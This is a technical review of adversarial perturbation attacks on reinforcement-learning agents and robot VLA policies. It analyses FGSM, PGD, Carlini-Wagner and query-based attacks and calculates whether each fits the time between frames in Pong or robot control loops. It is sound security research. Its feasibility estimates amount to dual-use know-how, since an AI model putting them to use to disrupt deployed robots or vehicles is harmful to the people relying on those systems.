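# Practical limits on adversarial attacks against agents in real-time environments: computation, environment control and memory access

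## How an agent is attacked while it runs, and what the attacker is assumed to control

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to collect more reward over time. In most recent work, the agent's policy, the part that picks actions, is a neural network. Small, well-chosen changes to a neural network's input, often too small for a person to see, can produce a badly wrong output. An attacked agent might miss the ball in a game or steer a vehicle the wrong way. Researchers have published many such attacks since 2017, mostly tested on video games and simulated robots. Whether an attack would also work on an agent running in real time depends on what the attacker can compute, control and overwrite before the next action is due. Researchers call the agent under attack the victim, and its policy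 stays fixed during the attack.

### The agent loop in Pong

Pong, a table-tennis game for the Atari 2600 console, is a standard test case. Two paddles bat a ball back and forth, and the first side to reach 21 points wins. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained an agent called the deep Q-network (DQN) to play Pong and six other Atari games from the screen alone. At each step the agent picks one of the legal moves. The emulator, a program that imitates the console, then updates the game and returns a new screen image (the observation) and a reward equal to the change in score. The agent has no access to the emulator's internal variables, and the reward for a good move can arrive long after the move.

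For that reason the agent aims at the return, the sum of all future rewards, and not at the next reward alone:

$$R_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,t'-t}\, r_{t'}$$

Here $T$ is the step at which the game ends, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The return reported in experiments is usually the undiscounted score, which in Pong is the agent's points minus the opponent's and runs from −21 to 21. A Q-value, written $Q(s,a)$, is the return the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and plays as well as possible from then on. The DQN takes a state as input and outputs one Q-value per action, and its policy is to take the action with the largest Q-value. An attack therefore only has to change which Q-value is largest, and all the values can stay plausible. Other agents output action probabilities directly, and many also have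 a critic, a network that estimates how good the current state is.

In Pong, the state is a frame stack: the last four processed frames, which the agent keeps and feeds to the network together. The game runs at 60 frames per second, and each frame is a colour image of 210×160 pixels. The agent turns each frame grey and reduces it to 84×84 pixels, and most of the attack experiments then scale brightness to run from 0 to 1. The agent needs more than one frame because, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, a single frame shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving. The state holds 4×84×84 = 28,224 numbers, of which only a quarter come from the current observation and the rest are already in the agent's memory.

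In the usual set-up, which *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) describes, the agent receives an image and chooses an action only on every fourth frame, and repeats that action in between. It therefore makes 15 decisions per second, and the four stacked images cover 16 game frames, a little over a quarter of a second of play. Some newer agents do not stack images. DreamerV3, which *CIVA* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attacks on Pong and two other tasks, uses each image to update a recurrent latent state, a running numerical summary of what it has seen so far.

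### Perturbations and the fast gradient sign method

A perturbation is a set of small numbers, one per pixel, that the attacker adds to the input. The bound ε limits the size of each number. An 8-bit image has 256 brightness levels, about 0.004 apart on a scale from 0 to 1, so ε = 0.01 allows each pixel to move by two or three levels. Published values of ε vary widely. Wang and colleagues use 24/255, or about 0.094, because they found that much smaller changes barely degraded DreamerV3. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) often cut an Atari agent's score by half or more with ε = 0.001.

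That last figure is a quarter of one brightness level, so rounding would erase the perturbation if the image were saved in 8 bits. An attacker can use a perturbation this small only by changing the pixel values after the last such rounding and before they enter the network. The smallest usable perturbation therefore depends partly on where the attacker can alter the data.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the standard account of why such small changes matter. Suppose the output is a weighted sum of the pixels. The attacker raises each pixel with a positive weight by ε and lowers each pixel with a negative weight by ε, so that every change pushes the output the same way. With $n$ pixels and weights of average magnitude $m$, the output shifts by $\epsilon m n$. For the Pong state and ε = 0.01, that is about 282 times the average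 magnitude, although no pixel has moved by more than one per cent of its range. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, which fits the Atari experiments in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Tekgul and Marchal, 2021), where noise did no significant damage.

A neural network is not a weighted sum, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that it behaves enough like one over short distances for the same trick to work. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the perturbation $\eta$ as

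$$\eta = \epsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

where $x$ is the input, $\theta$ the network's weights, and $y$ the output from which the attacker wants to drive the network away. The loss $J$ is a number that grows as the network's output departs from $y$, and the gradient $\nabla_x J$ lists how fast $J$ would grow if each pixel became slightly brighter.

For an image classifier, $y$ is the correct label. A game has no labelled correct moves, so Huang and colleagues assumed that a well-trained agent usually picks the right one and used its preferred action as $y$. A DQN picks the action with the largest Q-value, so a slight change to a pixel almost never alters its choice, and the gradient is zero nearly everywhere. They therefore converted the Q-values into probabilities with a softmax function, but only to compute the attack. In one of their Pong examples,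 the agent responds well to the clean input but misses the ball and loses the point when the input is perturbed. A variant that changes a few pixels by a lot, instead of all of them by a little, produced a fake ball below the real one.

Working out the formula takes two trips through the network. In the forward pass the state enters at the first layer, each layer transforms what the previous one produced, and the Q-values come out at the end. The victim does this anyway whenever it chooses an action. The attacker computes the loss from the result, but the loss alone gives no hint as to which pixels to change. That takes a backward pass, or back-propagation, which starts at the loss and applies the chain rule of calculus one layer at a time, using the weights and the intermediate values from the forward pass, until it reaches the pixels. It yields all 28,224 slopes in one sweep. The attacker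 keeps their signs and multiplies by ε. (Training uses the same procedure to adjust the weights. Here the weights stay put and the picture changes.)

FGSM makes this round trip once per state. Iterative methods repeat it, taking a small step each time and moving the perturbation back within the bound if it exceeds it. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies* (2026) describes an attack of this kind on a surgical robot, which starts afresh at every timestep while the robot operates. The paper also describes an offline alternative that reuses one perturbation across observations.

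### What the attacker knows and where the attacker can act

A white-box attack uses the victim's weights, which back-propagation requires, and a black-box attack works without them. The US standards institute NIST (2025) also includes knowledge of the training data in its definition of white-box, and calls the cases in between gray-box. It concedes that white-box assumptions are very strong and defends them mainly as a way to test a system against the worst case.

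Some black-box attackers can send queries, meaning inputs of their own choosing, and see the outputs. Others train a surrogate, a policy of their own for the same task, compute the perturbation on it, and hope it also works on the target. Huang and colleagues tried the surrogate method and found it weaker than the white-box attack but still damaging in most games. *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Peng and colleagues, 2019) sorts attacks by which of three things they need, namely the network's architecture, its weights, and queries to it.

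When an agent is attacked while it runs, what the attacker can change matters at least as much as whether the attacker knows the weights, since knowing them does not by itself allow any changes. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) identifies four kinds of information that pass between agent and world at each step and that a third party could alter: the world's state, the observation, the action and the reward. "State" here means the true condition of the world, such as the ball's position inside the emulator, and not the input to the policy. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey, adds the policy itself as a fifth target. Only the state, observation and action remain as targets in this report, because the policy is assumed to be fixed, and a policy that has finished learning does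 not use its rewards to choose actions, so falsifying them would not change how it plays.

The observation, however, needs to be split up because an image passes through several stages before the network receives it. This gives an attacker five points of access to an agent that works from pixels. Most of the robot and car examples below come from Xiao and colleagues.

| Point on the loop | What the attacker alters in Pong | A counterpart in a robot or car |
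|---|---|---|
| The world | The ball or paddle inside the emulator | The surface of the road, or how a robot's mass is distributed |
| The sensor signal | The 210×160 colour frame on its way to the agent | Images on a wireless link between robot and computer |
| The processed frame | The newest 84×84 grey image | Malicious code in the software that handles camera images |
| The stored frames | The three older images in the stack | The control program's own memory |
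| The action | The move on its way to the emulator | A Bluetooth command to a motor |

Papers that describe attacks on "observations" can assume quite different attacker powers. Huang and colleagues perturb the policy's whole input, which for these agents consists of the newest frame and the stored ones. Tekgul and Marchal perturb frames after they have been resized and converted to grey, so their attacker needs access to the victim's image-processing software, or at least the ability to imitate its effect. Wang and colleagues let the attacker change only the current image, not the actions, rewards, environment or latent state.

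### Four demands and a time budget

*CopyCAT* (Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin, 2020) and a paper by Tekgul and Marchal a year later both argue that earlier attacks, however damaging in the laboratory, require things that an attacker of a running agent would not have. Both papers also propose their own attacks, so their criticism helps make the case for those proposals. Together, the papers identify four such requirements.

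- Heavy computation at every step. Hussenot and colleagues object to any method that has to craft a new perturbation for each input, since that means back-propagating through the victim's network between one frame and the next. Both papers single out a 2017 attack by Yen-Chen Lin and colleagues, which solves a full optimisation problem for each state it perturbs.
- Repeated queries. Some attacks feed the victim many perturbed versions of the current state and compare its responses before settling on one.
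- An environment that the attacker can pause or reset. Tekgul and Marchal say that iterative attacks put the environment back to an earlier point in order to search for the best perturbation. They add that one of the attacks by Xiao and colleagues, which builds its perturbation from the opening states of each game, has to freeze the game while it does so. The conference slides for the same work, by Tekgul, Wang and colleagues, also rule out replaying an earlier state or delaying the task.
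- Write access to memory. FGSM in its usual form perturbs all four frames of the stack, and by then the victim has already stored three of them clean.

Hussenot and colleagues raise the first and last of these, and Tekgul and Marchal raise all four. Both papers also use the self-driving car as an example, because it too may choose its actions from high-dimensional sensor input, and because an attacker who misled it could cause a disaster or, in Hussenot and colleagues' scenario, take the car anywhere. A car on a road must also keep responding to surroundings that no attacker can stop or rewind.

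For the first demand, Tekgul and Marchal supply a yardstick. An attacker who intercepts a frame must compute the perturbation, add it and pass the frame on early enough for the victim to respond before the next frame arrives. The time available is

$$T_{max} = \frac{1}{\text{frame rate}} - \text{response time}$$

where the response time covers the victim's forward pass and the execution of the chosen action. At 60 frames per second the interval is 16.7 milliseconds. Tekgul and Marchal measured a $T_{max}$ of 16.3 milliseconds for a DQN playing Pong, so the victim itself uses only about 0.4. For two other types of agent on the same game the budget was 15.7 milliseconds, and for two simulated walking robots it was 7.9. An attack that exceeds the budget must either hold up the environment or let frames go by untouched. Only the online cost, the computing done at each step while the victim runs,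 counts against it. The offline cost, which the attacker pays before the attack begins, does not.

The definition allows the attacker only one frame interval, which is strict when the agent chooses an action only on every fourth frame, or about every 67 milliseconds. An attacker who needs to alter only the frames that the agent uses could have up to four times as long to prepare each perturbation, provided the perturbation does not depend on the frame it is added to.

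## The time needed to compute a perturbation

The time needed to compute a perturbation depends on how many passes the attack makes through the network and how long each pass takes. Attacks range from one forward and one backward pass to tens of thousands of passes. A forward pass takes less than half a millisecond for an Atari agent and several seconds for some current robot policies.

### Passes through the network

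FGSM needs one forward and one backward pass through the network per frame. In their survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024) estimate that projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard iterative attack, needs tens to hundreds. Each PGD step starts from the image that the previous step produced, so the attacker cannot run the steps in parallel.

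The Carlini-Wagner attack approaches the problem from the other end. FGSM and PGD fix the bound ε and look for a damaging perturbation within it. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, look for the smallest perturbation $\delta$ that changes the network's output, by minimising

$$\lVert \delta \rVert_p + c \cdot f(x+\delta)$$

The first term measures the size of the perturbation. The function $f$ is zero or negative exactly when the network gives the wrong answer, and the constant $c$ sets the weight of $f$ relative to size. If $c$ is too small, the optimiser shrinks the perturbation until the network answers correctly again, and if $c$ is too large, the perturbation is larger than necessary. The attack therefore tries several values of $c$ by binary search. For each value, it runs the Adam optimiser for many iterations, each of which needs a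 forward and a backward pass.

The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) says that Carlini and Wagner's attack is often much slower than the others in the library, and that fixing $c$ in advance speeds it up. *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks* (2018) gives the attack's original settings as 20 restarts and 10,000 iterations. Schott and colleagues estimate that it needs thousands to tens of thousands of backward passes per input. Carlini and Wagner reported that no attack took longer than a few minutes on any one image, which was not a problem for them because a photograph does not change while the attacker works on it.

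### Timings on Pong

Tekgul and Marchal timed several attacks on a computer with two 12-core Intel Xeon processors and an Nvidia Quadro P5000 graphics card. Against the DQN, FGSM took 1.3 of the 16.3 milliseconds available per frame. Against agents trained with two other algorithms, PPO and A2C, it took 2.1 of 15.7 milliseconds. Adding a perturbation computed in advance took 0.027 milliseconds. The slowest attack they timed, which averages gradients over the opening states of a game, took 5 to 7 seconds. On the two simulated walking robots, whose networks are smaller, FGSM took about a third of a millisecond out of 7.9.

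An iterative attack repeats FGSM's forward and backward pass, so these figures can also be used to estimate roughly how long the methods that Tekgul and Marchal did not time would take. About 12 gradient steps fit into the DQN's time budget (16.3 ms ÷ 1.3 ms), and about 7 fit into that of each of the other two agents. A Carlini-Wagner run of 1,000 iterations would take 1.3 seconds, in which the game advances 78 frames.

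This bears on a claim in *CopyCAT* that its own experiments contradict. In their review of earlier work, Hussenot and colleagues call the back-propagation that FGSM needs "not feasible in real-time". A few pages later they need a rival to compare with their own method, and choose FGSM because it is the fastest available attack that can force a particular action. There they describe both methods as usable in real time and theirs as merely faster. They give no timings for either statement. Tekgul and Marchal's measurements support the second one, since a gradient step uses between 8 and 13 per cent of the budget on Pong. Hussenot and colleagues are on firmer ground when they rule out full optimisation at every step. (FGSM's need for write access to memory is a separate problem.)

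An attacker does not need a graphics card. In *ACADIA*, Ali, Al Ameedi and colleagues (2022) assumed an attacker with an ordinary processor and ran their Atari attacks on two CPU cores of a free cloud service. Against an undefended DQN on Pong, they tested both untargeted attacks, which only try to stop the agent from taking its preferred action, and targeted attacks, which try to force a randomly chosen action.

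| Attack | Time, untargeted / targeted | Length in Pong frames | Success, untargeted / targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 6 / 6.3 ms | 0.4 | 85% / 35% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 94 / 117 ms | 6–7 | 100% / 100% |
| Carlini-Wagner, 20 steps | 21 / 26 ms | 1.3–1.6 | 100% / 16% |
| Carlini-Wagner, 120 steps | 118 / 119 ms | 7 | 100% / 16% |
| Carlini-Wagner, 1,000 steps | 716 / 963 ms | 43–58 | 100% / 100% |

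Even on this hardware, FGSM finishes well within one frame. It changes the agent's action in only 85 per cent of attempts, but that is enough to make the agent lose every game 21–0. The full Carlini-Wagner attack takes more than 40 times as long as the deadline allows, in line with the estimate from Tekgul and Marchal's figures.

More surprisingly, the untargeted Carlini-Wagner attack still succeeds every time when shortened to 20 steps. It then takes 21 milliseconds, so a somewhat faster machine would bring it within the budget. Only an attacker who wants a specific action needs the long run, because the targeted version still fails five times out of six at 120 steps. These results are not quite comparable with those for PGD, because Ali and colleagues held the gradient attacks to ε = 8/255 but measured Carlini-Wagner perturbations by their overall size. A short run may therefore have succeeded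 by making larger changes.

The table also suggests that some of the measured time was not spent running the network. A Carlini-Wagner step needs at least as many passes through the network as a PGD step, yet it took about 1 millisecond, while the PGD step took nearly 5. The most likely explanation is overhead in the PGD software. If so, a more efficient program could do 20 gradient steps in far less than 94 milliseconds.

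Ali and colleagues proposed three iterative attacks, which took between 82 and 141 milliseconds on Pong. They describe anything under 140 milliseconds as realistic and their attacks as ready for time-sensitive applications. At 60 frames per second, 140 milliseconds is more than eight frames, so by Tekgul and Marchal's criterion none of the three would work on Pong on that hardware.

The difference between one step and twenty matters most when the victim has some protection. Ali and colleagues also attacked a DQN trained with RADIAL, a method for making agents resistant to perturbations. One-step FGSM, which was fast enough for real-time use on their hardware, changed the agent's action in 28 per cent of attempts, and the agent still won by an average of 20.7 points. PGD with 20 steps, which was too slow, changed it in 99 per cent, and the agent lost by 20.9. More computation did not always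 help, since the 1,000-step Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded against the same agent 3 per cent of the time.

### Larger policies

These timings all come from networks that are very small by current standards. Many robots now run vision-language-action (VLA) models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. Developers usually train them to imitate human demonstrations, sometimes with reinforcement learning afterwards, but the training method does not change the gradient calculation. Whether a gradient attack is fast enough to use against such a model depends mainly on how much of the available time the model already uses.

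Let φ be the fraction of the control period (the time between one call to the policy and the next) that the victim's forward pass takes up. Suppose a backward pass costs as much as two forward passes. Each gradient step then costs three forward passes, one to run the network on the attacker's copy and two to come back. After $k$ steps the victim still has to process the perturbed image, which adds one more. If attacker and victim have equally fast hardware, everything fits into the period only if

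$$(1+3k)\,\varphi \le 1 \quad\text{or}\quad \varphi \le \frac{1}{1+3k}$$

The limit on φ is 25 per cent for one gradient step, 6 per cent for five, under 2 per cent for twenty, and 0.03 per cent for a thousand. The DQN on Pong needs about 0.4 of every 16.7 milliseconds, so its φ is roughly 2 per cent. The formula then gives a maximum of 14 steps, close to the 12 calculated from FGSM's measured time.

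The two-to-one ratio comes from studies of training. Hobbhahn and Sevilla of the research organisation Epoch AI counted the arithmetic operations in the backward and forward passes and found ratios between 1:1 and 3:1, with 2:1 typical of deep networks trained on large batches. In most layers, the backward pass calculates both the error signal for the previous layer and the changes to the layer's own weights, with about the same number of operations for each. An attacker needs only the error signal, so software that skips the weight calculation would reduce a gradient step to about two forward passes and raise the limit for one step from 25 to 33 per cent.

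In *Same Path, Less Time*, Chen (2026) timed real-time chunking, a technique that back-propagates through part of a robot policy while it runs to keep successive plans consistent. The technique made each call about 1.8 times as long. Its gradient goes back only to the planned actions, so an attacker's gradient, which has to reach the camera image, would take somewhat longer to compute.

Applying the formula also requires knowing how often the robot calls its policy. A VLA model usually produces a sequence of future actions, called an action chunk, in a single call. *VLALagBench* (2026) gives the example of a robot that receives ten actions, carries out the first five and then switches to a new chunk. The control period is therefore the time the robot takes to carry out the actions it uses from each chunk. This can be many times the 50 milliseconds that a single action lasts on a common test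 robot.

In *VLA-HWBench*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) timed 18 open VLA models on two small computers suitable for use on board a robot. On one of them, the Nvidia Jetson AGX Thor, a call took between 77 milliseconds and 6.3 seconds. *TurboVLA* (2026) reports a much faster policy that runs 32 times a second on an RTX 4090 desktop graphics card. Chen gives about 150 milliseconds for π0.5, a widely studied model, on a robot that carries out eight actions per chunk. The table assumes that every action takes 50 milliseconds and that, for models other than π0.5, the robot uses the whole chunk.

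| Policy | Time per call | Control period | φ | Gradient steps that fit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 77 ms | 1,500 ms | 5% | 6 | Xu and colleagues |
| TurboVLA | 31 ms | 600 ms | 5% | 6 | *TurboVLA* |
| GR00T N1.7 | about 119 ms | 800 ms | 15% | 1 | Xu and colleagues |
| π0.5 | 150 ms | 400 ms | 37% | 0 | Chen |
| VLA-0 | 6,300 ms | 400 ms | over 1,500% | 0 | Xu and colleagues |

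A forward pass of π0.5 takes about 400 times as long as one of the Pong agent, but its control period is only 24 times as long. Back-propagation is therefore too slow for some robots of 2026, although that old objection was wrong for Atari. X-VLA and TurboVLA leave time for several gradient steps, though the TurboVLA figure excludes the time to prepare the image and move it to the graphics card. By contrast, VLA-0 takes far longer to choose eight actions than the robot takes to perform them. Nine of the 19 configurations that Xu and colleagues tested on the Jetson could not keep pace with the robot even without an attacker.

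Making a policy faster can also give an attacker time for more gradient steps. Xu and colleagues sped up GR00T N1.7 by a factor of 2.6 with compilation, specialised software and lower numerical precision. That would reduce its φ to about 6 per cent and allow five gradient steps instead of one, if the attacker's backward pass sped up as much. It might not, because software built only to run a model may not support back-propagation.

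An attacker can also save time by back-propagating through only part of the network. *ADVLA* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) attacked OpenVLA, an earlier model, through the component that encodes the camera image, bypassing the much larger language model behind it. The attack changed the image to make its encoding as different as possible from the original, rather than to produce a particular action. With ε = 4/255, four steps per image raised the average failure rate on simulated tasks from 23.5 to 90.7 per cent, and six raised it to 100 per cent. Each step took about 0.06 seconds on an H100, a data-centre processor. Six steps therefore take about 0.36 seconds, in which a robot that acts every 50 milliseconds would take seven actions. The simulated results do not reflect this delay, because the simulator can be paused while the perturbation is computed.

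Zhang and colleagues present their method as far faster than an earlier attack that needed about 15 hours to produce a single visible patch. That speed helps someone who wants to test many images quickly. It matters less to an attacker of a running robot, who can spend the 15 hours before the attack and then use the finished patch without further gradient steps.

### Faster hardware and later deadlines

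The attacker need not use the same hardware as the victim. If the attacker's is $s$ times as fast, the condition becomes

$$\varphi \le \frac{1}{1+3k/s}$$

For π0.5, hardware 1.8 times as fast is enough for one gradient step, and hardware nine times as fast is enough for five. A data-centre processor might well be that much faster than a robot's onboard computer, but the attacker then has to send it each image and get the perturbation back, and the transfer also counts against the time budget. Malicious code on the robot avoids the transfer but has to share a processor with the victim. Once φ reaches 100 per cent, no hardware is fast enough, because the victim's own pass fills the whole period.

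The formula treats the end of the control period as a hard deadline, as it is in a game that advances 60 times a second whatever the agent does. Many robots can wait longer. Chen describes the default as stop-and-wait, in which the robot carries out part of a chunk, then stands still while the policy computes the next one. With π0.5, the pause lasts three control steps. One gradient step on equal hardware would lengthen it to twelve, which would be noticeable, but the perturbation would arrive in time to be used.

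Other robots keep carrying out the old chunk of actions while the policy computes. Chen derives how long a call may take before such a robot runs out of actions. With chunks of 50 actions and a new request after every eight, the limit is 21 control steps, or 1.05 seconds, just enough for π0.5's own pass and two gradient steps. At that limit, the robot would be acting on images about a second old.

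This kind of delay is harmful in itself, and it also adds to the robot's existing delays. *Toward Real-Time VLAs* (2026) measured the existing delays separately on a real robot. The camera and its connection took about 50 milliseconds, the policy 62, and the motors 15, or about 127 in total. A gradient step on equal hardware would add about 185 milliseconds, more than doubling the time between an event and the robot's response.

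Robots do not necessarily fail at such speeds, though. The policy in *Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (2026) takes 68 milliseconds per call and can replan 14.7 times a second if it does nothing else, which puts φ at 100 per cent. Adding a second model that rewords the robot's instructions during the task cuts this to 3.6 times a second, but the combined system was still more reliable than the policy alone. One gradient step per call would slow the original policy to almost the same rate, 3.7 times a second. On a robot like this, an attack that exceeds the limit slows the robot down, which could reveal the attack if someone monitors the timing.

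### Attacking fewer frames

If each perturbation takes too long, an obvious response is to compute fewer of them. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, proposed an attack that strikes only when a mistake would be costly. In Pong it makes little difference what the agent does while the ball is far away, and a great deal when the ball is about to reach the paddle. Their strategically-timed attack detects such moments from the agent's own preferences:

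$$c(s_t) = \max_{a}\, \pi(s_t,a) - \min_{a}\, \pi(s_t,a)$$

Here $\pi(s_t,a)$ is the probability that the policy gives to action $a$. For a DQN, the attacker first converts the Q-values into probabilities. $c$ is large when the agent strongly prefers one action to another, and the attacker perturbs the frame if $c$ reaches a chosen threshold. Across five Atari games, this attack did as much damage as one that perturbed every frame, while attacking a quarter as often on average.

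Striking less often makes an attack harder to detect, which was Lin and colleagues' aim, but it does little to ease the time limit. The attacker cannot tell whether a frame is worth attacking until it arrives, and the perturbation depends on the frame's contents, so the attacker has exactly as long to compute it as someone who attacks every frame. The three steps without a strike free up processor time, but the attacker cannot use it to compute the next perturbation, because the next frame to attack does not exist yet. Hussenot and colleagues briefly make this objection, as do Tekgul and Marchal.

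Striking less often reduces the average computation by a smaller proportion than the number of strikes, because the attacker must run the network forward at every step to compute $c$, even when no attack follows. If a backward pass takes as much computation as two forward passes, an FGSM strike at every step takes the equivalent of three forward passes per step, and a strike at every fourth step takes an average of one and a half.

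Lin and colleagues made the problem worse by using the Carlini-Wagner method for each strike. They chose it because defences already existed against simpler attacks, and used it as a targeted attack, aimed at the agent's least preferred action. They stopped the optimiser as soon as the perturbation was smaller than 0.007, so their runs may have been shorter than the standard ones. But Ali and colleagues' targeted runs of 120 steps mostly failed, and their successful ones took 963 milliseconds. Four consecutive decisions in Pong last 267 milliseconds, so the attack would overrun even if the strikes were evenly spaced and it could use all the time between them. The timing rule does not depend on Carlini-Wagner, and with FGSM the attack would fit the available time on Pong, because FGSM fits even when used at every step.

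The same paper contains a second attack, which is meant to steer the agent into a chosen situation some steps later. Schott and colleagues list it as needing two forward passes and one backward pass, once the attacker has trained a model that predicts future frames. The original procedure needs much more computation. At each step, Lin and colleagues sample 2,000 possible action sequences, predict where each would lead, keep the best 400 and repeat. They then run Carlini-Wagner to make the agent take the first action of the resulting plan.

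It is more useful to reuse work from earlier frames, because consecutive frames look much alike and a direction that misled the agent a moment ago may still work. Schott and colleagues describe a 2020 attack by Ezgi Korkmaz that keeps a running average of gradients from past frames. It makes one forward and one backward pass per frame, the same as FGSM, so it can meet any time limit that FGSM can.

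## Querying the victim repeatedly

An attacker who lacks the victim's weights but can send queries can estimate the gradient by changing each pixel slightly in turn and measuring how the output changes. For an Atari agent, this takes tens of thousands of queries per state. Other attackers send no queries while the victim runs, but they first need a copy of the environment, a copy of the victim or long recordings.

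### Estimating a gradient from outputs

The finite-difference method measures the slope of the loss $L$ at pixel $i$ with two queries, one with the pixel slightly brighter and one with it slightly darker:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_i} \approx \frac{L(s+h\,e_i)-L(s-h\,e_i)}{2h}$$

Here $s$ is the state, $h$ is the size of the test step, and $e_i$ is an array that is 1 at pixel $i$ and 0 elsewhere. Once the attacker has all the slopes, the rest of the attack is the same as FGSM. One 84×84 frame has 7,056 pixels, so it needs 14,112 queries, and the full stack of four frames needs 56,448.

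Xiao and colleagues used finite differences against several agents, including one that drives a car in the racing simulator TORCS. They report that the method needs 14,112 queries per image, but their driving network takes 12 image channels, so a full estimate of its gradient would need 169,344 queries. On TORCS, the method did more damage than perturbations computed on a separately trained surrogate.

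To reduce the number of queries, they relied on the tendency of large slopes to cluster in one part of an image. Their adaptive sampling first measures the slope at some randomly chosen pixels. It keeps the pixels whose slope reaches a threshold $\theta$, measures their neighbours, keeps those that reach the threshold, and so on. Ten rounds took about 1,230 queries per image and 100 rounds took about 6,000. The attacks did about as much damage as those that used every pixel.

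The paper also proves when this is better than picking pixels at random. Let $P$ be the proportion of pixels in the image whose slope reaches the threshold, and let $p_1$ be the probability that a pixel only just above the threshold has a neighbour below it. Adaptive sampling finds more of the large slopes if $p_1 < 1-P$, or in other words if the neighbour of an important pixel is more likely to be important than a random pixel is. A second result limits the total error of the estimate to

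$$S\,C\,h^2 + (n-S)\,\theta$$

where $n$ is the number of pixels, $S$ is the number that reach the threshold, and $C$ depends on how sharply the loss curves. The first term is the error from using a test step of finite size. The second covers the skipped pixels, each of which may have a slope of up to $\theta$. This limit applies only if the search finds every pixel above the threshold, and it can miss a cluster if none of the random starting pixels lands near it.

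The shorter searches also produce sparser perturbations. With 1,230 queries, the attacker measures at most 615 of the 7,056 pixels. The FGSM formula leaves the other 91 per cent unchanged because their estimated slope is zero.

### How long the queries take

The time budget Tekgul and Marchal measured for the DQN on Pong implies that the agent responds in about 0.37 milliseconds. The table uses that figure for an attacker who sends one query at a time to a private copy of the victim. The last column is for an attacker who can query only the deployed agent, which makes 15 decisions per second. The adaptive sampling counts come from TORCS, so they would be somewhat different on Pong.

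| Estimate | Queries | Private copy | Deployed agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pixels, four frames | 56,448 | 21 s | 63 min |
| All pixels, one frame | 14,112 | 5.2 s | 16 min |
| Adaptive sampling, 100 rounds | about 6,000 | 2.2 s | 7 min |
| Adaptive sampling, 10 rounds | about 1,230 | 0.46 s | 82 s |

The budget is 16.3 milliseconds, which is enough for 44 queries, or the slopes of 22 pixels.

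The deployed agent answers once per decision, however fast the attacker's computer is. Pong advances about 4,900 frames while the agent answers 1,230 queries, so the gradient is out of date by the time it is computed. The estimate is also invalid unless the attacker freezes the game, because finite differences compare outputs for the same state with one pixel changed. The method needs the agent's Q-values or action probabilities, but a deployed agent usually reveals only its action.

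A private copy avoids these problems, and the attacker can also query it in parallel. The 14,112 queries for a frame do not depend on one another, so with enough hardware the whole estimate could take little longer than one response. It would still require 56,448 forward passes for the full state, compared with the equivalent of about three for FGSM. Adaptive sampling needs fewer queries but gains less from parallel hardware, because each round depends on the previous round's results. Even at 0.37 milliseconds per round, 100 rounds would take 37 milliseconds and miss the deadline, while ten would take about 4.

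It is not obvious who would have a copy of the agent that answers queries but hides its weights, though Xiao and colleagues suggest that consumer products containing trained agents could make such copies common. The attacker would buy the same product as the victim and experiment on it at home. If the attacker managed to extract the weights, the queries would be unnecessary.

Xiao and colleagues also contradict themselves about speed. In their summary of attacks, they mark both finite differences and adaptive sampling as too slow for real time, but in their discussion they say that both can run faster than FGSM because they avoid back-propagation. They give no timings. FGSM took 1.3 milliseconds on Pong, so ten rounds of adaptive sampling would take about 350 times as long on a single copy of the victim, and a full estimate for one frame about 4,000 times as long. Avoiding one backward pass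 saves far less time than thousands of extra forward passes take. Both methods are therefore too slow for any ordinary attacker, and could be faster than FGSM only for one with enough hardware to run thousands of queries at once.

### Searching for a few pixels

An attacker does not need a gradient to change the agent's action. Qu, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Minimalistic Attacks*, searched directly for a handful of pixels that would do it, using only the victim's action probabilities. They score each candidate perturbation $\eta$ by

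$$\max_{j\neq o}\,\pi(a_j\mid s+\eta)-\pi(a_o\mid s+\eta)$$

where $a_o$ is the action the agent would take on the clean input. If the score is positive, some other action has become more likely, and the search stops. A genetic algorithm maintains ten candidates, each a list of pixel positions and brightness changes. It keeps the best two, produces new ones by recombining and randomly altering them, and gives up after 400 queries. No small ε applies here, so a chosen pixel can change to any brightness.

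The attacker also saves effort by leaving most frames unchanged. It uses the agent's action probabilities to choose which frames to perturb, as in Lin and colleagues' strategically-timed attack. In Breakout, changing one pixel in an average of six frames out of 535 reduced a DQN's score from 224 to 13.7. In Qbert, changing two pixels per attacked frame reduced a DQN's score from 10,000 to zero.

At 0.37 milliseconds each, 400 queries take 148 milliseconds, or about nine frames. But if a private copy can process all ten candidates in one pass, the search needs only 40 to 50 passes, which take 15 to 18 milliseconds. This time is close to the budget on Pong, and many searches would finish early.

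Qu and colleagues attacked four randomly chosen frames in each of six games, starting some of the searches from the pixels that had worked on the previous attacked frame. These searches usually succeeded much sooner, and in some cases the old pixels worked without any search. Qu and colleagues conclude that real-time attacks requiring little or no computation are a real possibility, but four frames per game is weak evidence of how often this happens. They also point out that some agents leave the attacker more time. In medical treatment, for example, there may be a delay between taking a patient's measurements and acting on them.

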